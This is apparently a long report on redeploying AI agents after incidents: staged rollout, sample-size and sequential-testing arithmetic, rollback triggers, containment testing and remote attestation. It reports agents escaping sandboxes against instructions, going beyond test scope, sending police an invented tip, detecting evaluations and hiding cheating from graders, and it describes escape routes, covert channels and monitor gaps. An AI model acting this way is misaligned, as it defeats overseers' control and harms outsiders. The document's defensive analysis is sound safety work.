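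Common rules could reduce the commercial pressure. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each agreed capability threshold. This would put companies that take precautions at less of a disadvantage. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play, so a developer could still be the one judging its own safeguards.

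A smaller operator can limit the problem without a permanent team of outside experts. The supply company could write its main resumption conditions before any incident and give a dated copy to an independent auditor. If it later wanted to accept 1,000 trial orders instead of 3,000, it would have to explain the change to the auditor before restarting the job. The auditor could also have a veto for the cell that serves hospitals, as long as the hospitals had another way to order supplies while the company gathered more evidence.

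## Increasing use in steps and knowing when to stop

Suppose the supply company has approved a repaired model for one of its 20 cells. The reviewers accepted the safety case, but it consists mostly of test results, so the company still needs to learn how the model behaves on real orders. It can do this by moving the model through four stages, each with a limit that staff relax only after seeing the results.

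| Stage | What the model does | What staff can learn | What they can't learn yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Works through recorded cases from the incident with the new safeguards on | Whether the repair handles the known failures | Whether the model fails in new ways |
| Shadow operation | Works on copies of current orders, while a simulator answers its tool calls | How it handles ordinary work | How suppliers and clients react to it |
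| Limited live use | Places real orders for one cell with few tools | How often it misbehaves when its actions have effects | Whether it has very rare failures |
| Wider use | Serves more cells or gets more tools | Whether the earlier results hold for other clients and tasks | What it would do with permissions it still lacks |

### Replay and shadow operation

Before OpenAI gave staff limited access again to its model for long tasks, it replayed a small set of reconstructed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitoring. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to end every program that the model had permission to end on that machine, which did no damage because it timed out. An operator should count a near miss like this as an incident, since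 the next command may not time out.

A replay can also fail to reproduce the fault. OpenAI notes that the model may not choose the same action again, because its outputs vary at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the unrepaired model repeats the fault in only half of the replays of a case, a single clean replay is very weak evidence that the repair worked. Five clean replays in a row are stronger evidence, because the unrepaired model would produce them only about 3% of the time. Staff should measure how often the old version repeats the fault before they test the new one.

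In shadow operation, the model works on current tasks but its actions have no real effects. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a similar method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. In the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

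The method greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real product. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. An operator could therefore get a reassuring result in shadow operation and still see many more incidents on the first live day.

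Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because the result of each tool call depends on outside systems. For internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' responses, then had a judge model try to tell simulated runs from real ones. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original run, the code as it was at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The supply company could give its simulator recorded responses from suppliers and read-only access to their stock lists.

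### Raising traffic and permissions separately

Staff can expand a model's live use by giving it more tasks or by letting it do more in each one. Doing both at once makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose the company expands the model from one cell to five and on the same day lets it open new supplier accounts. Incidents then rise from one a week to ten. Five times as many tasks would account for five of these, but the other five could come from the new permission or from clients in the four new cells, so staff wouldn't know which change to reverse.

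The two changes also need different evidence. More traffic mostly gives the model more chances to do what staff have already watched it do, but a new permission lets it do things that no earlier task tested, so the count of clean tasks has to restart from zero. It makes sense to add the permission in one cell first and extend it to others once that cell has built up its own record.

The time a model is allowed to run is also a kind of permission. OpenAI's model for long tasks was told to post the results of one experiment only on Slack. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. If OpenAI had limited every task to 30 minutes, it would probably have seen no escape, however many tasks the model completed, and would have learned little about how the model behaves over an hour.

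OpenAI followed this cautious order in its October restart by leaving live internet access off, but its condition for the next step is vague. Engadget reports that access will stay off until better safeguards justify it, and that OpenAI hasn't explained what those safeguards would be.

### How many clean tasks are enough

Suppose the old model misused a login about once in 100,000 tasks. Staff want to know whether the repaired model is any better, and so far it has caused no incidents. If *p* is the chance of an incident in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is

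(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If a model fails at a rate of *p* per task, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Staff therefore need about 3/*p* clean tasks to exclude a failure rate of *p* or higher at 95% confidence. The 95% is the chance that a model with that failure rate would fail at least once in that many tasks, not the chance that the repaired model is safe.

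To exclude the old rate, the company needs 300,000 clean tasks. One cell handles 50,000 a day, so this takes 6 days. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 requires 3,000,000 clean tasks, which takes 60 days on one cell or 3 days on all 20.

Running all 20 cells would take only three days, but if the repair has failed, it would cause ten incidents a day, compared with one every two days for a single cell. One cell is therefore much safer if staff need a day to notice and respond. A compromise is to run one cell for 6 days, five cells for another 6, and then all 20. The count would reach 1,800,000 after 12 days and 3,000,000 a little over a day later, provided nobody changes the model, its tools or its permissions during that time.

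A strict test will also reject some good repairs. A model that has improved tenfold, to 1 incident in 1,000,000 tasks, still has about a 26% chance of failing a test that requires 300,000 tasks without an incident. For misused logins this is probably acceptable, because another week of work is less harmful than an intrusion.

These figures assume that staff see every incident. If monitoring catches only 75% of them, the company needs 3/(0.75*p*) clean tasks, which take 80 days instead of 60. Staff can estimate the catch rate by planting harmless imitation incidents, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the monitor catches 30 out of 40, its true rate could be as low as 59%, which would require about 102 days. No number of apparently clean tasks can rule out a kind of incident that the monitor can't detect.

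Ruling out unfamiliar failures requires even larger samples. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the lowest rate they could exclude was about 1 in 35,000. With the same number of samples, the 3/*p* rule would have given about 1 in 233,000 for a known failure that the monitor never misses.

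### Checking the results every day

In practice, nobody waits 60 days to look at the results. Daily checks are essential for safety, but they distort the statistics if staff can also declare success on any day the results look good.

A milder kind of incident, an order above a client's spending limit, also used to happen once in 100,000 tasks. One such order needn't end the trial, so staff plan three checks. The model passes if it has no incidents after 300,000 tasks, at most one after 474,000, or at most two after 630,000. An unrepaired model has only a 5% chance of passing each check. But because it needs to pass only one of the three, its overall chance of passing is about 9.4%.

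Restarting the count after each incident is much worse. An unrepaired model gets a new 5% chance of passing each time, so after 20 attempts, or about five weeks on one cell, it has a 64% chance of having passed at least once. If it passed, staff would see 300,000 clean tasks in a row and might well believe the model had improved.

Sequential testing corrects for this by setting rules that hold however often staff look. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, they compare two possible rates, here 1 in 100,000 for a failed repair and 1 in 1,000,000 for a good one. They expand use once the results are at least 20 times more probable under the lower rate. With *n* tasks and *k* incidents, this happens when

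0.000009*n* − 2.303*k* ≥ 2.996.

The model therefore needs about 333,000 clean tasks to pass, or 6.7 days on one cell, and each incident adds about 256,000 tasks. An unrepaired model has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if staff check after every task. This takes less than a day longer than a single check at 300,000 tasks.

The same comparison shows when to give up. The results favour the higher rate by 20 to 1 if the model has two incidents within its first 179,000 tasks, or three within 435,000. If the model's true rate lies between the two, the test could run for a long time, so the company should also set a deadline and keep the model at its present stage if the test is undecided by then.

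### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula treats every task as an independent trial, but many tasks are nearly identical. Suppose the 300,000 clean tasks are 3,000 standing orders that agents repeated 100 times each. If misbehaviour depends on the type of order, the company has tested only 3,000 cases and can rule out only faults that affect more than about 1 order type in 1,000.

Incidents can also come in bursts. About 700 agents joined the July attack at OpenAI after many of them had exchanged messages. If incidents always came 700 at a time, an average rate of 1 incident per 100,000 tasks would mean one burst in every 70 million tasks. A trial of 300,000 tasks would have less than a 0.5% chance of including a burst, so staff would almost certainly see no incidents and conclude that the model was safe.

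For rare and severe harms, the test itself is too dangerous. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. At the supply company, a failure that rare would still happen about every ten days at full service. Ruling it out would take 30 million tasks without a failure, or 600 days on one cell, and if failures did occur at that rate, the company should expect three in that time. It is better to remove the permission that makes such harm possible, or to search for the failure deliberately. For such a search, Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the situations in which misbehaviour seems likely, then correcting the estimate for having overrepresented them.

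Users change as well. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods. The choice of first users matters for the same reason. By starting with clients who place simple orders and have other suppliers, the company limits the harm but learns less about hospitals. That seems right for the first stage, as long as the company doesn't treat the results as evidence about hospitals.

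An attacker who has found a way to misuse the agents may wait while the model serves a single, closely watched cell, because they can do more harm once all 20 cells run the model and staff have relaxed the monitoring. Clean orders from ordinary clients are not evidence that no such attacker exists, so the company needs testers who attack the live cell, and it should keep the monitoring in place after the full return.

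A model may also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Needham and colleagues that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. Williams and colleagues also showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional evaluations as evaluations, but 5.4% of those from real use. In tests of whether it would scheme against its overseers, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use.

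A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but the researchers also found that this kind of reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated use. Their simulation, which starts from real conversations, reduced the problem considerably, and GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of those records as evaluations. This is a good reason for shadow operation to use copies of real orders instead of invented ones. The evidence is weaker for agents, because these comparisons used ChatGPT conversations, and an agent in a restricted cell could notice that some of its usual tools are missing.

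### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A staged release can fail even with plenty of data if staff measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and gave the update to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions.

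A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people often like agreeable answers and more users would only have added statistical confidence to the same result. The training had a similar weakness, since OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial separately, which is another reason to test the exact combination that will go live.

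The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people during those days, but only if OpenAI had been looking for sycophancy.

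Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. It also admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its deployment process. By 2026, Williams and colleagues were forecasting emotional reliance, though not very accurately. They predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 32.1.

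### Gemini's images of people

Google had a more visible fault and was slower to return to service. In February 2024 it launched an image feature in its Gemini app, and about three weeks later it paused the feature's ability to draw people. Raghavan (2024) explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those with a particular historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

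Google turned off only one capability, generating images of people. Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised extensive testing before turning it back on. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also promised better launch processes and red-teaming in a note to staff (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024).

Gemini's ability to generate images of people came back about six months later, when Google's *New in Gemini* announced an early version for paying subscribers, starting in English. The feature still blocked photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google then extended it to tools such as Gmail and Docs. Li later found it working on some free accounts (*Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*).

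Google sensibly expanded the number of users while keeping restrictions on content. But it had replaced the underlying image model, Imagen 2, with Imagen 3, so the February results were of limited use for predicting how the new version would behave. In its announcement, Google mentioned improved evaluations and red-teaming but gave no results or thresholds, so outsiders can't judge from it whether six months was too long or too short. Staged release also suited this fault better than GPT-4o's, because users can see at once that a historical picture is wrong but may never report flattery they enjoy.

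### Rollback triggers

A *rollback trigger* is an observation that returns a unit to an earlier stage or stops it. As with resumption conditions, staff should write the triggers in advance, and they should rehearse the action for each one. OpenAI's 24-hour rollback would have been slow for agents placing orders.

Counts of confirmed incidents are not enough, since staff may learn of a problem first through indirect signs. Microsoft recommends watching for unusual patterns in outputs, sudden increases in user reports, changes in the confidence scores of safety classifiers, and unexpected behaviour after an update. These signs are less certain than a misused login, so they can reasonably lead to a pause in expansion before anyone decides on a full stop. The supply company might use these triggers:

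| Observation | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| An agent tries an unapproved credential, even if the gateway blocks it | Stop the unit and withdraw the login tool wherever the same version runs |
| Agents exceed clients' spending limits twice within 179,000 tasks, or three times within 435,000 | Return the model to shadow operation |
| The activity log has a gap | Stop live orders and exclude the affected period from the clean count |
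| The monitor catches fewer than 75% of planted incidents | Stop expanding, repair the monitor and recalculate the number of tasks needed |
| Client complaints double within a day | Hold traffic at its present level while staff read the complaints |
| Misbehaviour is more than five times as common as shadow operation predicted | Return to the previous stage and find out why the simulation was wrong |
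| An experienced tester objects to the model's behaviour, although the measurements look good | Stop expanding until staff can explain the objection |
| Someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools | Return to one cell and start a new count |

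## Testing whether an isolated unit stays isolated

Running a repaired model in one cell limits the damage only if the model can't get out of that cell. In early July OpenAI blocked the escape routes it knew about, and agents were back on the internet less than two days later. Calling a unit "isolated" is therefore not enough. Staff have to break the claim into statements that a test could disprove. For cell 7 at the supply company, there might be three:

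| Statement | Test | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the cell can reach the internet, apart from 40 approved suppliers | A tester inside the cell tries to contact a server that the company has set up outside | The server receives any data at all |
| Nothing in the cell can exchange data with cell 8 | Staff put a made-up secret in cell 8 and ask a tester in cell 7 to find it | The tester reports the secret |
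| Nothing in the cell can change the cell's own limits | A tester with full control of one machine tries to add a 41st supplier | The approved list changes |

OpenAI's requirement, quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, is that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". The model that got out in September had only limited access, which it used to put questions to a public chatbot, so someone could argue that the access wasn't "arbitrary" and didn't break the rule. Counting any data at all as a breach would prevent staff from having that argument after an incident.

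OpenAI has also set a stricter standard. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes it as saying that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". An ordinary connection check falls well short of this, because it shows only that the boundary contains a program that isn't trying to escape.

Even a basic check of isolation is better than none. In the cyber evaluations that Anthropic disclosed this summer, Claude models were told they had no internet access when they did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. Trying to load a web page before the first run would probably have revealed the mistake.

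### What each layer assumes

OpenAI uses several layers of isolation for its research workloads. Each one can fail if an assumption behind it is wrong:

| Layer | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits the files, programs and permissions an agent can use | Staff have set it up correctly, and the operating system underneath has no flaw that an agent can exploit |
| Virtual machine | Gives the workload its own operating system | The software that runs the machine is sound, and nothing it shares with the physical computer can carry data out |
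| Cluster network | Blocks traffic between machines | The services it still lets through can't be used for anything else |
| Cloud perimeter | Blocks traffic between the whole cluster and the internet | Agents can't get hold of the accounts that control it |

Sandboxes commonly fail because of configuration errors, so their strength depends heavily on how often staff set them up wrongly. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested frontier models on containers, a type of sandbox in which separate programs share one operating system, and released 18 escape scenarios of varying difficulty. The models escaped reliably when the weakness was a common configuration error or an exposed control, and sometimes escaped through weaknesses in the container software or the core of the operating system.

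A virtual machine provides stronger isolation, but it still needs some connection to the outside to be useful. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, notes that people want to see the agent's screen, move files in and out, and usually give it some network access. Its title claims that agents with strong hacking skills can escape, although the firm says people long accepted that agents could not escape through these connections.

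### How much several layers help

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting through each of three layers, and the layers fail independently. The chance that it gets through all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a fault that defeats all three layers at once. The total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 1.01%,

which is about 81 times higher. A fourth layer with the same 5% failure rate would barely help, because the total would still be just over 1%. Halving the chance of the common fault would reduce the total to about 0.51%, so that is usually the better use of the engineers' time.

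Layers of isolation can share a fault when they depend on the same service. If one login system controls the sandbox, the network and the cloud accounts, an agent that takes it over may be able to open all three. Layers can also share a fault through widely used software. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool. The Straits Times reports that the flaw affected Node.js, Bun and Envoy, popular programs for running web services and directing traffic. An operator who used two of these programs in different layers could have the same flaw in both.

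The agent's own ability also makes failures less independent, since an agent that is good enough to break one layer is more likely to break the next. Suppose one model in ten has a 40% chance of getting through each layer, and the other nine have a chance of about 1.1%. The average is still 5% per layer, but the chance that a randomly chosen model gets through all three is now about

0.1 × 0.4³ = 0.64%,

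or 51 times the original figure. For the strongest model alone it is 6.4%. An operator should therefore estimate the failure rates for the model it wants to contain, and repeat the test when a more capable one arrives.

### OpenAI's tests of its own boundary

The most detailed public example of isolation testing comes from OpenAI, which described its new training environment on 23 October 2026. Its models now practise browsing on stored web pages, but according to Business Standard, OpenAI kept outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI does not consider complete isolation feasible at present.

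OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its research infrastructure to find weaknesses. *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes three goals: to reach the live internet, to cross an internal security boundary, and to communicate with agents in other sandboxes. These goals closely match the first two statements in the table for cell 7.

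The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber. OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. Over the campaign, they used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

They found several classes of weakness:

- previously unknown software flaws, some of which agents combined to escape from a virtual machine;
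- configuration errors that let them move between internal systems;
- faults in the services that still had outside connections;
- ways for agents on separate virtual machines to communicate through shared hardware or storage.

The third class is the most worrying. OpenAI says its agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of these services, and that the vulnerabilities gave them limited forms of internet access. The company had already removed many connections after the July incident and had kept these because it decided it needed them.

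The hidden communication is less alarming because, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI usually told the agents which channel to try or how to use it, and because most of the channels are slow and difficult to use. The tests show that virtual machines on one physical computer aren't fully separate, but not that agents would find these channels on their own during ordinary work.

OpenAI repaired flaws, tightened its network restrictions and reported its findings to software vendors. It also contributed fixes to open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor, and added a check for agents that coordinate secretly. Some of this work began well before the September pause. One of the public security notices dates from February, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

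### What OpenAI's claim covers

OpenAI's main conclusion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), is that its agents found no way onto the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. They may still have found routes that were hard to use, or easy ones that the monitors would have noticed. TechCentral.ie reports that the monitors catch every attempt to get around security, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's statement makes.

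The claim therefore relies partly on monitoring, which protects the internet only if a person or an automatic system stops the agent in time. In the September incident, staff began reviewing the alert quickly, but Diario TI reports that the automatic stop failed and that they cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. An escape can therefore last for hours even when monitoring detects it. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers and says it will not resume training that model.

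Testing on copies was sensible, because an attack on the live system could have caused another incident. But a copy can differ from the original, especially after months of changes. The September escape came from a configuration error, and such errors may exist in the live system but not in the copy. Staff could reduce this problem by running a short, closely supervised escape test in the live environment before each major run, as Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to do.

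The agents also found fewer weaknesses as the campaign went on. This could mean that few remained, or equally that the agents had run out of ideas for finding the rest. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today, and has reserved compute for continuous testing.

### What makes a boundary test informative

If testers find nothing, the boundary may be sound or the testers may be unskilled. Staff can tell which by planting known faults in a copy of the unit and counting how many the testers find.

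Suppose the supply company thinks there is a 30% chance that cell 7 has a serious weakness. It plants ten faults, and its testers find eight of them but no real weakness. If a real weakness would be as easy to find as the planted ones, the chance that one exists falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 7.9%.

If the testers find three of the ten planted faults, the chance falls only to about 23%, so the company learns very little from the test. Ten faults is also a small sample, and even if the testers find eight, their true success rate could be as low as 49%. The planted faults must also resemble real ones. Public scenarios such as the 18 escape tests are useful for comparing testers, but their solutions may be in a model's training data, so the company should write some scenarios of its own.

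Testers also need enough time, because a test that lasts an afternoon is weak evidence about a service that will run for a year. A large service can use as many tokens in a few weeks as the hundreds of billions used in OpenAI's testing. If each of the supply company's million daily tasks took 20,000 tokens, its agents would use 300 billion in 15 days. This comparison understates OpenAI's testing, though, because its testers spent nearly all their effort trying to escape, and most of the company's agents would never try.

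Access to the source code makes the test harder for the containment to pass, which is useful because real agents may obtain internal documents or learn about the system over time. Testers should also start at different points. If they always start inside the sandbox and each layer stops 95% of attempts, only about one attempt in 400 will get through the first two layers and test the third. OpenAI therefore ran extra tests in which the agent had already escaped its sandbox, evaded the monitors and taken full control of its host machine, to see whether it could still reach the internet.

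This is also the right way to test OpenAI's August goal that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet. At the supply company, staff could give a tester control of the logging service and see what the tester can reach from there. They should repeat this for every service on the company's map of connections. This takes more work than a single test from inside the cell, but it can reveal common faults that the single test would miss.

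When testers repeat an attack after a repair, they should also try variations on it, because engineers may have blocked only the original method.

### Using a developer's models to test its own boundary

OpenAI has good reasons to test the boundary with its own models. They are among the strongest available, and they are the models the boundary has to contain. Using another company's model would mean giving it the source code and a list of weaknesses, which would create a new security risk.

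The main disadvantage is that similar models may miss the same faults. This can make a boundary look safer than it is. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses, which suggests that it finds about half of everything. The total would then be about

(20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Together the teams have found 25 weaknesses, so about five remain. But if both teams use the same model, they will tend to find the same weaknesses. With 14 in common instead of 10, the estimated total would fall to about 21, and the teams would have found 21. Staff would conclude that almost none remained, although there might be many that this model can't find.

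A model could also find a weakness and not report it. There is no evidence that OpenAI's testers did this, but some of its models have tried to hide their cheating from graders, so the concern is reasonable. Staff can partly guard against this by planting faults. If a model exploits a planted fault and leaves it out of its report, staff know they can't trust its other reports. However, a model that recognised the planted faults could report all of them and still hide a real one, so staff should check the testers' actions as well as their reports.

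Human testers and models from other developers can cover some of the gaps. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring and a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. A company like OpenAI could assign far more people to this work.

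METR and Redwood's review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim in October. The review also gives the public limited evidence, because METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently say what it had removed.

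### What offline operation costs

Disconnecting a unit from the internet removes a large class of risks but also makes some work harder. The most complete version is an air gap, in which nothing physically connects the computers to the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would require companies to station research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI's compromise is cheaper, but its testers found many faults in the services it kept connected.

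A stored copy of the web will also lack some of the pages that agents need. In September, the agent that escaped was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. According to Diario TI, it began looking for other routes after its search tool returned nothing useful. An incomplete copy can therefore encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Before each run, staff should check that the stored pages contain what the agent needs for its task.

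OpenAI says live internet access is unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. Cyber evaluations can be an exception, because a real attacker can download new tools and look things up. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave agents live access in a July evaluation for this reason. OpenAI reports that some agents went beyond the scope of the test. UK AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Offline testing would have prevented the agents from affecting the live internet, but it might have underestimated what they could do with newly downloaded tools. Evaluators can add likely tools to the offline environment, but they can't include everything an attacker might think of.

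Anthropic accepted similar drawbacks in October. It had already moved its riskier cyber tests into stronger sandboxes, but then found problems in evaluations unrelated to hacking. Claude models had submitted real forms on live websites and exploited a flaw in a university's server. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

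On 9 October, Anthropic announced that it was extending its restrictions on live internet access to all internal evaluations. The restrictions will remain until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others, so there will be fewer results to compare with those of other developers.

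This drawback seems reasonable to accept while Anthropic's monitoring is still slow to find such cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic discovered the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. An offline evaluation would have prevented the model from sending the tip, even though nobody had thought to forbid it.

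Anthropic also tested its new detection and blocking tools by replaying the reported cases. The tools blocked every one, but a replay covers only known behaviour. The restrictions apply only to evaluations, but one of the reported cases happened during ordinary work. An Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 when the model used an access token to query a state agency's database without paying the fee.

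The supply company can replay old orders offline and run new models on copies of current orders, but its agents must reach suppliers to place real ones. For live work, the most it can do is allow the 40 approved sites and block everything else. Each of those sites could then act as a shared service between cells. If agents in cells 7 and 8 can both write to the same supplier's message page, they may be able to communicate through it, so staff should treat the two cells as one unit when containing an incident.

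## Proving to outsiders what an isolated unit is running

The supply company can test cell 7 whenever it likes, but a supplier whose systems the company's agents entered can't. The supplier receives orders over the internet and has to take the company's word that they come from a repaired model in a restricted cell. With *remote attestation*, the supplier can check a statement, signed by the unit's hardware, about what software that hardware has loaded. Anyone who acts on a claim about a unit, as the supplier does here, is a *relying party*.

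### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force, RFC 9334) divides the work of proving what a machine is running among several roles. The *attester* is the machine in question, such as a server in cell 7. The *verifier* checks its evidence, and the *relying party* uses the result to decide what the machine may do. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware. A *reference value provider* supplies the measurements that approved software should produce.

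A measurement is usually a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. With a common form of attestation, the check runs like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. Hardware in the server signs the nonce together with the measurements of the loaded software. The software can't read the signing key.
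3. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer through a chain of certificates, that nobody has revoked them, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. It compares the measurements with the expected values and signs the result.
5. If the result is good, the supplier opens a connection or releases a key.

The nonce stops a server that has been tampered with from sending evidence it saved beforehand. But the nonce proves only that the hardware signed the evidence recently. The hardware may have measured the software weeks earlier, when the server started, and the evidence would not show any change in memory since then.

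The measurements build on one another. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, permanent code in the machine measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core before running it. The core could then measure an application. If someone subverts the lowest layer, none of the measurements above it are reliable.

Evidence can reach the supplier in two ways. In the "background-check model", the supplier receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. In the "passport model", the server obtains a signed result from the verifier and shows it to every supplier. With 20 cells and 40 suppliers, background checks would require 800 appraisals at each renewal, compared with 20 for passports. However, a passport can remain valid after the state it describes has changed. If staff find a fault an hour after the verifier issues a 24-hour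 passport, suppliers could still accept it for another 23 hours. After an incident, a 15-minute passport seems better, even though the verifier would have to issue 1,920 a day for the 20 cells.

The choice of verifier also matters, because a supplier gains little if the operator checks its own evidence. InfoQ (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert provides independent attestation for Google Cloud, in addition to Google's own verification. The security firm NCC Group (2025) tested attestation in Google's Confidential Space with verifiers from Google and Intel. The IETF draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) describes arrangements in which the relying party creates or checks the nonce. A supplier in that role wouldn't have to rely on the verifier to establish that the evidence is fresh.

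A machine can also pass every check without being one of the machines that should be running. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The supplier therefore needs a list of the servers that belong to the restored cells as well as the hashes of the approved software.

### Trusted execution environments

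Proof of what a server loaded has limited use if an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's rights, can alter the software afterwards. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system that hosts it. On servers, a TEE is often a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the host doesn't have. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

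Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes NVIDIA's current arrangement. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the hardware encrypts its links to the main processor and to other GPUs. A relying party checks a signed statement about the virtual machine together with a separate report from the GPU.

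According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's older H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, while the newer B100 generation encrypts both. An operator that spreads a model over several H100s has to send the traffic between them through the host to keep it secure. A supplier should therefore ask which chips a unit uses.

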